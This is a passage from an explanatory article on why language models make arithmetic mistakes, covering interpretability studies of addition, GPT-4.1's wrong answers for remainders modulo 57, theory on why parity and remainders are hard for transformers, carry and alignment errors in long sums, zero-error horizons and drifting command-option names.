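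They also examined why the method fails. On failed problems, the applicable neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer than on successful ones, even though there were more of them on average. For instance, a neuron that responds to most even first numbers might not respond to 226. A model that adds up many small contributions can therefore fail on one problem and succeed on another that looks just like it, whereas a person who has learned a faulty rule for borrowing gets a predictable class of subtractions wrong.

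The digit groups and the bag of heuristics may be two descriptions of roughly the same thing. In a small check, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group and one for even results in the units group. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism. The two teams still disagree about how organised the process is, and so about whether to call it an algorithm. On either account, the answer is the number that best fits several partial clues about its size and digits. None of the studies reports a later step that checks this answer against the rules of arithmetic.

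### From sums to remainders

These clues work for addition because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. Some remainders are just as easy, since the circles of period 2 and 10 give the remainders modulo 2 and 10 directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on one remainder problem, *a* mod 2, and it worked well. But 2 is one of the helix's periods, so this result is little evidence that it would work for remainders after dividing by 57.

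Better evidence comes from calendar questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers them by ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle, where moving halfway round would give the same answer.

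The patching results support this. When the researchers took the relevant part of the model's internal state from the August question and inserted it into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. The states for totals of 3 and 15, which both lead to March, produced different numbers when inserted into a sum. The researchers also found 28 neurons in one layer that help with addition whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers.

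Llama answered 82% of month questions correctly when the gap was at most twelve months, and most of its errors came from questions that ran past December, where it had to convert the total back into a month. When it got a question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, inserting its internal state into a sum still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of trials. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to take the remainder. Feucht and colleagues also report that it was "surprisingly unable" to do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24. It represents the months as a circle, but apparently does not use that circle as a general tool for dividing by 12.

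Much of this research concerns models that are small or old by current standards:

| Study | Models whose insides it examined | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | mainly GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights); also GPT-J and Phi-2 | addition |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | the four basic operations |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | mainly addition of numbers up to 99 |
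| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | addition and subtraction |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | months, weekdays, hours and addition |
| Fu and colleagues | models with up to 671 billion weights | mainly how models represent numbers |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, is the only commercial model described here whose internal calculations researchers have traced. Current models may do more in a single pass or calculate differently.

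### What GPT-4.1 answered for 1025 mod 57

The LessWrong forum post *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?* tests a larger model, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, on an awkward divisor. The poster asked it 56 questions of the form "What is 970 modulo 57? Answer with the number only.", one for each number from 970 to 1025. Since 17 × 57 = 969, each correct answer is the number minus 969, so the answers run from 1 to 56 in order.

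For the remainder when 1025 is divided by 57, GPT-4.1 gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. The right answer is 56. Dividing a whole number by 57 can't leave a remainder larger than 56, so the model put 99% of its probability on two impossible answers.

The other answers were less absurd. GPT-4.1's wrong answers were usually within 3 of the right one, and it did much better towards the lower end of the range, though not on every question. Its top answer usually had a probability above 80%. Sometimes it split the probability between two neighbours, as with 1018, where it gave 60% to 52 and 40% to 53, although the right answer is 49. The poster says that 57 and the range of numbers were the first they tried. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern, with a spike in wrong answers around 1000.

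The poster compares this to the two paths in Claude, since 58 and 59 are at least close to 56. The research on addition suggests a more specific explanation, but it is an inference that nobody has confirmed inside GPT-4.1. The model probably has no useful circle of period 57, because little in ordinary text would train it to form one. It therefore has to rely mainly on an estimate of size, which isn't precise enough to determine the exact answer.

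The errors fit this explanation in two ways. An estimate of size can explain why the model favored 59 over 2, but a circle of period 57 can't, because both numbers are the same point on it. The errors also resemble those of GPT-2-XL after it lost its short periods, when its answers had about the right size but the wrong last digit. GPT-4's errors on sums showed the opposite pattern, since they were multiples of 10.

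The last digit of a number doesn't determine the last digit of its remainder, so the usual way of finding a last digit doesn't help here. For example, 925 and 1025 both end in 5, but they leave remainders of 13 and 56 when divided by 57. A model that had found the exact product 17 × 57 = 969 could finish with an ordinary subtraction, so errors of 1 to 3 suggest that GPT-4.1 often had only an approximate value for the number to subtract.

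Tokenization may also help explain GPT-4o's trouble around 1000. If these models split numbers the way GPT-5 does, 970 to 999 are single tokens, while 1000 and above become two. The post doesn't test this explanation.

One commenter found a similar but slightly different error in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Given "15 mod 7 =", it assigned the highest probability to 8 and the next highest to 1, the correct answer. Eight is congruent to 15 modulo 7 but too large to be the remainder, whereas 59 is not congruent to 1025 modulo 57. Gemma may just have subtracted 7 once. The commenter linked to a tool for tracing the calculation but did not report a result from it.

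### Whether an instant answer is a fair test

Another commenter objected that "Answer with the number only" is like asking a person to guess very quickly. Most people could see that 57 goes into a thousand a bit less than 20 times, but that wouldn't help them estimate the remainder. By that standard GPT-4.1 did surprisingly well. The commenter also expected that a model allowed to think first would notice that 59 is impossible as a remainder and correct it almost at once.

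The poster conceded that such errors may not matter if they occur only when someone forces a quick answer. But the poster argued that AI systems may sometimes have to decide quickly, and that people need to predict how a system will fail. A person who understands remainders and has to guess would pick some number from 0 to 56, perhaps 20. That guess would probably be much further from 56 than 59 is, but it would at least be a possible remainder. It bothers the poster that no person who understood the question would answer 59. Tests are harder to design for a system whose mistakes are so unlike human ones.

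The objection is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a measure of how well GPT-4.1 can divide. But its answer of 52 for 1018 is more likely to mislead someone than its answer of 59 for 1025, because 52 is a possible remainder and a reader would have to do the calculation to see that it is wrong. Allowing written steps doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a model can still write a step's result without working it out on the page, as GPT-4.1 apparently did with 44² in the decryption problem.

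## Why remainders and parity are hard to learn from examples

If GPT-4.1 has no useful circle of period 57, it may have seen too few examples in training, or remainders may be hard for this kind of network to learn even with many examples. Researchers have studied this by training small networks only on remainders. These networks can learn them, but with far more difficulty than ordinary addition, and two theoretical results help explain why.

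### How much a single symbol matters

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of positions where changing the symbol alone changes the output. The remainder modulo 10 is the last digit, so its sensitivity is 1 even for a fifty-digit number.

Changing any single digit of a number changes its remainder modulo 57. Raising or lowering a digit by δ, which is between 1 and 9, changes the number by δ × 10ᵏ, where k is the digit's place counted from the right, starting at 0. The remainder stays the same only if 57 divides that change. Since 57 = 3 × 19, the change would have to be divisible by the prime 19, but neither δ nor any power of ten is.

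| Number | Digit that differs from 1025 | Remainder mod 10 | Remainder mod 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1025 | none | 5 | 56 |
| 1026 | units | 6 | 0 |
| 1035 | tens | 5 | 9 |
| 1125 | hundreds | 5 | 42 |
| 2025 | thousands | 5 | 30 |

The extreme case is the parity of a bit string, which is a row of 0s and 1s. Parity is even or odd according to the number of 1s in the row, so flipping any bit reverses it. (This is a different question from whether a whole number is even.) Theorists usually average the sensitivity over all 2ⁿ strings of n bits:

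average sensitivity of f = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (number of bits of x whose flip changes f(x)), summed over all strings x.

A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change its output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For the parity of n bits, it is n. For majority, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, it grows only like √n, because one flip changes the answer only when the two counts are nearly equal. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

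This contrast between moduli appears in training. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on arithmetic with numbers of up to five digits. The models learned modular addition for the moduli 100 and 1000, where only the last two or three digits matter, but none learned it for 101 or 128. The remainder modulo 128 depends on the last seven digits, which includes every digit of a five-digit number. Yet their models got every ordinary sum of that length right.

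A theorem in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) supports this. Given unlimited training, an idealised transformer that has learned modular addition can extend it to longer numbers if the modulus divides a power of ten, but runs into difficulty otherwise. This makes sense because, for other moduli, the extra digits in a longer number affect the answer, and the training examples had no digits in those places.

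### Why a sensitive transformer is fragile

In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but they could not get training to find such a solution. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation for the gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn in training.

The argument starts from attention, which combines information from different positions by taking a weighted average. If the average runs over all n positions, flipping one bit shifts it by only about 1/n. Attention can avoid this dilution by concentrating on a few positions, and transformers learn functions that depend on only a few bits. But parity depends on every bit, so attention can't concentrate on a few positions without missing bits that affect the answer.

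The network therefore has to magnify a tiny shift until it reverses the answer. Large weights or layer normalisation can do this. Layer normalisation is a standard step that rescales each vector, which enlarges the differences between entries that are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer needs larger weights or more magnification from layer normalisation as inputs get longer if the average sensitivity grows much faster than √n, as it does for parity but not for majority.

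But magnification also enlarges the effect of small errors in the weights. Suppose we nudge all the weights by a tiny random amount and measure the square of the change in the output, averaged over inputs and nudges. This average is one measure of what researchers call sharpness. If the outputs are +1 and −1, the theorem gives, for very long inputs and however small the nudge,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / n − (a term that shrinks as the network's vectors get longer).

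For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, which is the change we would see if every answer of +1 or −1 collapsed to 0. For majority it is close to 0 or below, so the theorem does not predict the same fragility. Training adjusts weights in small steps, and a solution is hard to reach this way when nearly all the settings around it fail. A network whose weights are slightly off may work on short strings, but it will fail on long enough ones.

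The theorem covers functions of bits with a single output, in the limit of very long inputs. It requires vectors with more than twelve times as many entries as the network has layers, which is true of typical models. It applies to encoders, in which each position can draw on both earlier and later positions, whereas chatbots mostly use decoders, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. It describes the settings around a solution, not the path that training takes. The theorem doesn't cover remainders of decimal numbers, although they share the sensitivity that causes the difficulty. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), the sensitivity of multiplication and of finding a median also grows in proportion to the input length.

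Experiments support the main idea. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority. They kept only the runs that learned the task, so some transformers can learn parity at these lengths.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, had less success with a different small transformer. On strings of eight bits, of which only 256 exist, it got between 49.7% and 59.1% of its own training examples right in five runs, when guessing would get about 50%. Theories that predict failure on parity because their idealised transformers cannot represent it at every length would not explain why a network failed to fit so few cases. Altabaa and colleagues therefore suspect that the main obstacle is training, and that sensitivity comes closest to explaining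 it. The better results in the earlier experiment suggest that success depends heavily on the setup, at least on short strings.

Most of the difficulty disappears if the network outputs the running parity after each bit. Each new value then depends only on the previous value and the next bit. When Hahn and Rofin tested this method, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

### Why the training signal can be nearly empty

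Hahn and Rofin's result concerns solutions that are hard for training to find. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) examine whether training moves toward a solution at all. In their problem, someone picks a large prime p and a secret multiplier a. The network sees examples of x paired with ax mod p and must learn to predict ax mod p for new values of x.

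Training relies on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce the penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the secret is

−2 × the average over x of tₐ(x) × g(x).

Here tₐ(x) is the target, a rescaled version of ax mod p, and g(x) is the rate at which the network's output for x changes with the weight. The average measures how well the target matches g, and g does not depend on the secret.

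The targets for different secrets are almost unrelated. Modulo 97, for example, the multiplier 40 sends x = 50 to 60, while 41 sends it to 13. Takhanov and colleagues proved that the typical correlation between two targets is at most about 1/√p. A single function g can't match many nearly unrelated targets, so for most secrets the average is close to zero. The gradient is then almost the same whichever multiplier is correct. Its variance over the possible secrets is at most about 1/√p, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the network.

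A method working from approximate gradients therefore needs substantially more than about p^(1/6) steps to tell the secrets apart. That is roughly 7 trillion steps for a prime near 2²⁵⁶, a size that cryptographers use, but only about 2 for a prime near 57, which is no obstacle. The theorem also concerns an unknown multiplier, whereas someone who asks for 1025 mod 57 has stated the whole problem. So it can't directly explain GPT-4.1's answer of 59. It does show that the gradient can carry almost no information about a simple modular rule, even with plenty of examples.

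In practice, models can fail with much smaller primes. Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, gave transformers the same kind of problem with numbers written as digits, for primes up to 293. Some models memorised their training pairs perfectly, but accuracy on new inputs was mostly 0%. The test was harsh, though, because a prime of that size allows fewer than 300 different pairs.

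### Sudden success on small tables

Other small networks have learned modular arithmetic almost perfectly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network had nearly memorised the training half within 1,000 steps. It did very poorly on the other half until about step 100,000, but got almost all of it right by about step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues call this late jump "grokking".

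Researchers found that a network trained on modular addition had arranged the remainders in a circle, as one would expect if it adds by rotation.

These networks had an easier task than a chatbot has. Each of the 97 remainders was a separate symbol, so a question contained only two numbers and its sensitivity could never exceed 2. Both numbers were already smaller than the modulus, so the network never had to reduce a string of digits like 1025. The whole table also has fewer than 10,000 entries, so training on half of it leaves only small gaps to fill. Still, the network failed to learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. It only memorised its examples, even when they made up 95% of the table.

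### Training on remainders and nothing else

To go beyond small tables, researchers have had to choose the training examples carefully. Much of this work comes from cryptography, because a network that learned modular sums well enough might help break certain codes. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2025), Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues trained transformers to add up to 128 numbers modulo 974,269. The best earlier results they list reached only six numbers and a modulus of 1,000.

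They observed that a modular sum is harder to learn the more times it wraps around the modulus, so they added many examples in which most of the numbers were zero. They also changed the penalty to keep the network from settling on a poor solution where training often gets stuck. For 16 numbers modulo 257, accuracy rose from 1.3% with ordinary training to 99.8%. But they counted an answer as correct if its error was at most 0.5% of the modulus. Modulo 257, this allows an error of 1, so 65 would pass when the answer was 66, and guessing would score about 1.2%. Modulo 974,269, it allows an error of 4,871.

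Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) also report exact answers in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*. Instead of adding zeros, they sometimes ask the network for the remainder modulo a multiple of the real modulus. The sum 50 + 40 + 30 = 120 wraps around 57 twice and leaves 6, but modulo 4 × 57 = 228 it doesn't wrap. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for sums of 16 numbers after training on a million examples.

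| Modulus | How the network receives each number | Extra zeros | Auxiliary modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | as a token | 80.7% | 98.9% |
| 97 | as a token | 1.1% | 81.9% |
| 257 | as a token | 0.4% | 21.7% |
| 97 | as a point on a circle | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| 257 | as a point on a circle | 63.8% | 99.4% |
| 433 | as a point on a circle | 45.7% | 98.5% |

The form of the input makes a large difference. In the lower half of the table, the researchers encoded the inputs as positions on a circle whose period is the modulus. In the upper half, the network had to find a suitable encoding itself, as a language model must, and it mostly failed for modulus 257.

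*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a chatbot's situation. The researchers trained a network to find aᵇ mod c, with c up to 100 and a and b up to a million. Each question included the modulus c, and the main version split numbers into groups of three digits, much as GPT-5's software does. The network got 13% of test questions right when they drew a and b evenly from the whole range for training, and 80% when they favoured small numbers.

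The network learned a few moduli early, including 2, 4 and 10, and most of the others in sudden jumps. Accuracy for 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, rose together from 20% to 100% within 25 rounds of training. This rise came after more than 1,700 rounds of 300,000 examples each, or over 500 million examples.

### What ordinary text supplies

None of these experiments trained a general language model, so applying their results to a chatbot is an inference. Remainders seem to be learnable, but the networks that learned them needed either a small table of ready-made symbols or a great many examples, often with a deliberate share of easy ones. Ordinary text probably contains too few examples, and it isn't selected to include enough easy ones. Jelassi and colleagues point out that most mathematics in training text involves small numbers, and that whole numbers of 15 digits or more almost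 never appear in print. Remainders modulo 57 must be rare for numbers of any length.

Two findings make the inference more plausible. Altabaa and colleagues tested five large pretrained models without letting them reason in writing first, and none could reliably find the majority in a string of 128 bits. Small transformers trained on that task learned it, so the transformer design alone can't explain the large models' failure. Llama 3.1 8B also failed at explicit arithmetic modulo 12 and 24, even though its training text must have included countless dates and times.

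A developer could fill the gap, since a computer can generate and mark millions of exercises on remainders. The jump in all the multiples of 23 also suggests that a network need not learn every modulus separately. But this would take a lot of training, and a one-line program already computes remainders perfectly.

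## How arithmetic errors grow with the length of the numbers

The large models of 2025 added reliably only when the numbers were short, even though sums are far more common than remainders in ordinary text and easier for small transformers to learn. The most detailed record of their errors comes from Bie and colleagues, who tested answer-only addition with numbers of up to a hundred digits. They marked leniently, passing a response if any number in it was the correct sum.

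At twenty digits, most of the models already made a noticeable share of mistakes. Some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones, so accuracy did not fall smoothly. The wrong answers explain much of this.

### Misaligned numbers and misjudged carries

In long addition, a person lines up the last digits of two numbers, adds the columns from right to left, and carries 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Most of the models' wrong answers look like a slip in this procedure.

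A misalignment error is the right answer to a sum in which one number has moved sideways. With 555555 and 123456, moving the second number one place to the right gives an answer more than eight times too large:

```
  555555          5555550
+ 123456        +  123456
--------        ---------
  679011          5679006
 correct       misaligned
```

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time, so few of the matches are likely to be coincidences.

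A close-carry error happens where a column only just reaches 10 or only just misses it. The model either carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. The sum 2746 + 5163 = 7909 offers three chances to do this:

| Column | Total, including any carry | Correct carry | Answer if the model gets this carry wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| units | 6 + 3 = 9 | 0 | 7919 |
| tens | 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 | 7809 |
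| hundreds | 7 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 8909 |

About a fifth of all columns add up to 9 or 10. If the first wrong digit in an answer were random, only about 2% of wrong answers would fit this pattern.

Together, the two patterns account for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long. These categories describe the answers and don't prove that a model performs long addition internally, but they show that the errors are far from random.

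Close-carry errors are probably harder for a reader to catch than misalignment errors. A misaligned answer usually differs from the right one in many places, and a reader can often spot it by roughly estimating how large the answer should be. A close-carry error may change only one digit in the middle of a long number.

### How tokens affect alignment

GPT-5's tokens group digits in threes from the left, so a 60-digit number divides evenly, while a 61-digit number ends in a single-digit token. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

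The leftover token changes the value of the tokens before it. In 123456 the token "123" stands for 123,000, but in 1234567 it stands for 1,230,000, and the model can work out which only from the number of digits that follow. This may be why short tokens lead to errors, though the experiment establishes only that the errors occur with them.

The size of the shifts also suggests that the errors come from how the models split numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which both appear to use three-digit tokens, most often misaligned the numbers by three places, the length of one token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use a separate token for each digit, typically misaligned them by one place. Bie and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, in which GPT-4 added more accurately when separators grouped the digits in threes from the right, as the commas in 1,234,567 do.

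Single-digit tokens wouldn't necessarily be better. The models that used them misaligned numbers more often overall, perhaps because they had three times as many tokens to line up.

### Small chances of error that multiply

Close carries allow a simple calculation of how errors grow. Suppose that a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, that earlier carries make no difference to later ones, and that it makes no other mistakes. It gets one close carry right with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on. For a sum with n close carries,

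P(correct answer) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 20, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A fifth of columns are close carries, so a pair of hundred-digit numbers typically has 20. The table gives results for other lengths.

| Digits in each number | Typical number of close carries | Correct sums if p = 0.01 | Correct sums if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 60% |
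| 100 | 20 | 82% | 36% |

A user who tried such a model on a few five-digit sums could easily conclude that it adds perfectly. For the model to get 99% of hundred-digit sums right, p would have to be about 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 close carries.

The formula also predicts where a model will make its first mistake. The probability of getting exactly i close carries right and the next one wrong is p(1 − p)ⁱ. To test this, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, chose p to match each model's overall error rate, and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The predictions were often close, particularly for Gemma 3 27B. But several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry than the formula predicts, so the chance of a mistake isn't quite the same at every close carry.

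In this account, accuracy depends on the number of near misses. A long chain of columns that each total 15 involves plenty of carrying but no near misses. This may help explain why accuracy in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) generally fell as numbers got longer but, at a given length, did not fall steadily as the chain of carries grew.

### A carry as a noisy estimate

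A model writes a sum from left to right, so at each digit it must predict whether the columns to the right will produce a carry before it has written their digits. A person adding on paper starts from the right and knows each carry before writing the digit it affects.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model estimates this as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They call the quantity the carry potential, Φ. To find it for one column, we add up the digits in each column to the right, divide the nearest total by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add the results:

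Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the column totals before any carrying. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits total 14 and the units digits total 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

Their noisy quantisation model adds a random error to Φ before the rounding (quantisation means turning a continuous value into one of a few fixed ones). The random error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

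Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The formula gives high error rates when Φ is near a whole number and low ones in between, so its graph looks like a row of bathtubs.

Wen and colleagues compared this with the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The off-by-one errors did cluster near whole numbers. The best fit, with σ at about 0.05, accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate.

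With that much noise, the predicted error rate is practically zero at Φ = 1.51, where the nearest whole number is almost ten standard deviations away. It is about 3% for the thousands column of 2746 + 5163, where Φ = 0.909. For 2746 + 5249, Φ in that column is 0.995, and the model would wrongly carry about 46% of the time, answering 8995 instead of 7995.

The two studies are linked because, when a model adds two numbers, a close carry is exactly a case where Φ is at least 0.9 and less than 1.1. If the noisy account is right, the single probability p in the earlier formula is an average over easy and hard close carries.

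Wen and colleagues also trained probes to read the column total and the carry from the model's last layer, then combined the two readings to predict each digit. The predictions were right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probe's column total with the true one raised this to 90.5%, while replacing its carry with the true one raised it to 96.0%. The carry is therefore the weaker of the two readings, which agrees with the rest of their account. They have not found where in the network the model computes the carry, and their evidence comes mainly from addition in models that read digits one at a time.

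If noise near a whole number causes the errors, long runs of columns whose digits add up to 9 should be the worst case. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, with no carry out of the top column, but 44445 + 55555 is 100000. Adding 1 to the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer, but Φ for the column to the left of the run rises only from 0.99999 to 1.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) reports that the unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small Alibaba model, got at most 2% of sums right at every length from 17 digits up. Rivadeneira Quintero then had a coding agent write extra attention heads and neurons for addition into the model without training them. All five resulting versions added every test pair correctly, up to 30 digits. By comparison, ordinary extra training on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits gave 91.5% accuracy at those lengths, 13% from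 13 to 20 digits and 0% on longer sums.

A transformer can therefore add long numbers far more accurately than trained transformers usually do, although some of the parts added to the model calculate at higher numerical precision than the rest. The hand-written versions can still give wrong answers when the digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns sum to 9. This happens in any given set of five columns only about once in 100,000 random sums, so the tests were unlikely to include such a case.

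### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

Long multiplication consists of small products and additions, so the same account might cover it too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this with five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The models had to answer immediately.

The account failed for two-digit multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the bathtub curve to Qwen3.5-2B's errors, it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line at their average would have (R² was −1.74, where a perfect fit scores 1 and the flat line scores 0). Carries still mattered, since accuracy generally fell as their number rose. But carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. The carry potential stays below 3 when adding three numbers but reaches 17 for 99 × 99. The model also has to combine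 several partial products, which may obscure any pattern around whole numbers.

Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. Chance would give about 44.4%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. If the correct digit is 4, for example, those four are 0, 2, 6 and 8.

Misjudging a carry by 1 can't produce this pattern, because it always changes whether the digit is odd or even. The number circles described earlier seem a more likely cause. A model that represents a digit's position precisely on the circle of period 2, but imprecisely on the circles of period 5 and 10, would get the parity right and the digit wrong. Bolton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but have not looked inside the model to check it.

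In the highest two columns, the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands, most errors were off by one, as in addition. The parity effect may be limited to a few models. It was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%), and absent in the small Llama and Gemma models. Those two got fewer than 30% of the products right, so their answers may have been too random to show any pattern.

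### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

An accuracy figure depends on which problems the tester includes. A model that gets 99% of products right may fail only on hard ones, or it may occasionally fail on 6 × 7. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) therefore measures the zero-error horizon, the largest size n for which a model solves every problem of size n or less. The tester has to try every problem up to that size, using a fixed prompt and choosing the most probable token at each step.

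For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a horizon of 126, so it correctly answered all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126. At the next size it answered 127 × 82 with 10314, when the correct product is 10414. Sato found much shorter horizons on other tasks:

| Task | Horizon | First failure | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
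| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10414 | 10314 |
| Parity of the number of 1s | 4 characters | 11000 | even | odd |
| Decide whether brackets balance | 10 characters | a string of 11 brackets | no | yes |
| Fewest colours for a network | 4 points | a network of 5 points | 2 | 3 |

The bracket question can be answered without matching pairs. A balanced string has as many closing brackets as opening ones, so its length must be even, and 11 is odd. Parity is also particularly hard for transformers according to the theory of sensitivity, though failing at five characters is surprisingly early.

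These results come from the version of GPT-5.2 released in December 2025, answering directly and without tools, although Sato reports that the version that thinks before replying often misjudged the brackets too. The horizon marks where the first error occurs, not how common errors are beyond it. Because a single error determines it, the horizon is useful as a warning but unstable as a score. When Sato tried five wordings of the multiplication question on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the horizon ranged from 26 to 43, so a horizon measured with one prompt doesn't guarantee correct answers with another.

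The horizon can still distinguish models with the same accuracy. The versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion weights both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42, respectively. The 1.5-billion version had a horizon of 20 and first failed on 1 × 21, answering 42. The 32-billion version first failed on 34 × 29, answering 1006 instead of 986.

That last error is off by 20, so the final digit is still correct. Across the family, the share of wrong products that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. GPT-5.2's mistake on 127 × 82 fits this pattern, since it is off by 100. Checking the last digit, which catches many human slips, would miss all of these errors.

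### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in these experiments, and results for their successors are harder to compare. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested models from earlier that year on 44 combinations of numerical task and number format. The tasks include comparing numbers and converting fractions as well as arithmetic, so the results don't measure addition alone. Accuracy still fell sharply with length. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 76.6% of the time at the shorter lengths and 40.2% at the longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%, and Gemini 3, on its lowest thinking setting, from 92.5% to 63.4%.

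Results are better on an informal test called *LLM Mental Math*, which asks each model for the same seven products five times, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. Seven products are too few to show how long the numbers can get before models become unreliable, and the factors are so tidy that some of the answers may well be in the training text. A perfect score also doesn't show whether a model wrote out the working or gave the product directly.

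For the models of autumn 2026, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) lists calculation errors on two problems. The largest error was 0.0007% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.0305% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and about 10.5% for GPT-6 Luna. The smallest errors may be only rounding and would rarely matter in engineering. An exact task requires every digit to be correct, and an error of 0.03% in a ten-digit sum can change the last seven digits.

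## How a model produces command options and code names

Long sums go wrong because a model has to work out many carries, each with some chance of error. An option name such as `--recursive` involves no carrying and takes only a few tokens, but a model can still get it wrong because the name is a convention that must be learned in training or found in the prompt. Although written working can lead a model to the right remainder, it can't supply a name that the model never learned.

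### Names that don't stay put

Option names are harder to remember because they change between versions. The help text of Anthropic's coding program Claude Code listed 62 long options in version 2.1.246 and 67 in version 2.1.322, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The help text deliberately omits a few more while their features are in preview. A model trained before the later version came out could not have learned what was new in it.

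People who know the subject can also make mistakes. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives `tar -xf archive.tgz` as a faulty command for unpacking a compressed archive because it lacks the `z` option for decompression. Old versions of tar needed the `z`, but current GNU tar detects the compression automatically, so the command works.

Manuals don't always make the correct syntax clear. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) reports one manual that gives `-V` two meanings, "no values" and "version". It also reports a family of tools that uses one hyphen in `-aesKey`, where most programs would use two.

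### From a likely word to an option that doesn't exist

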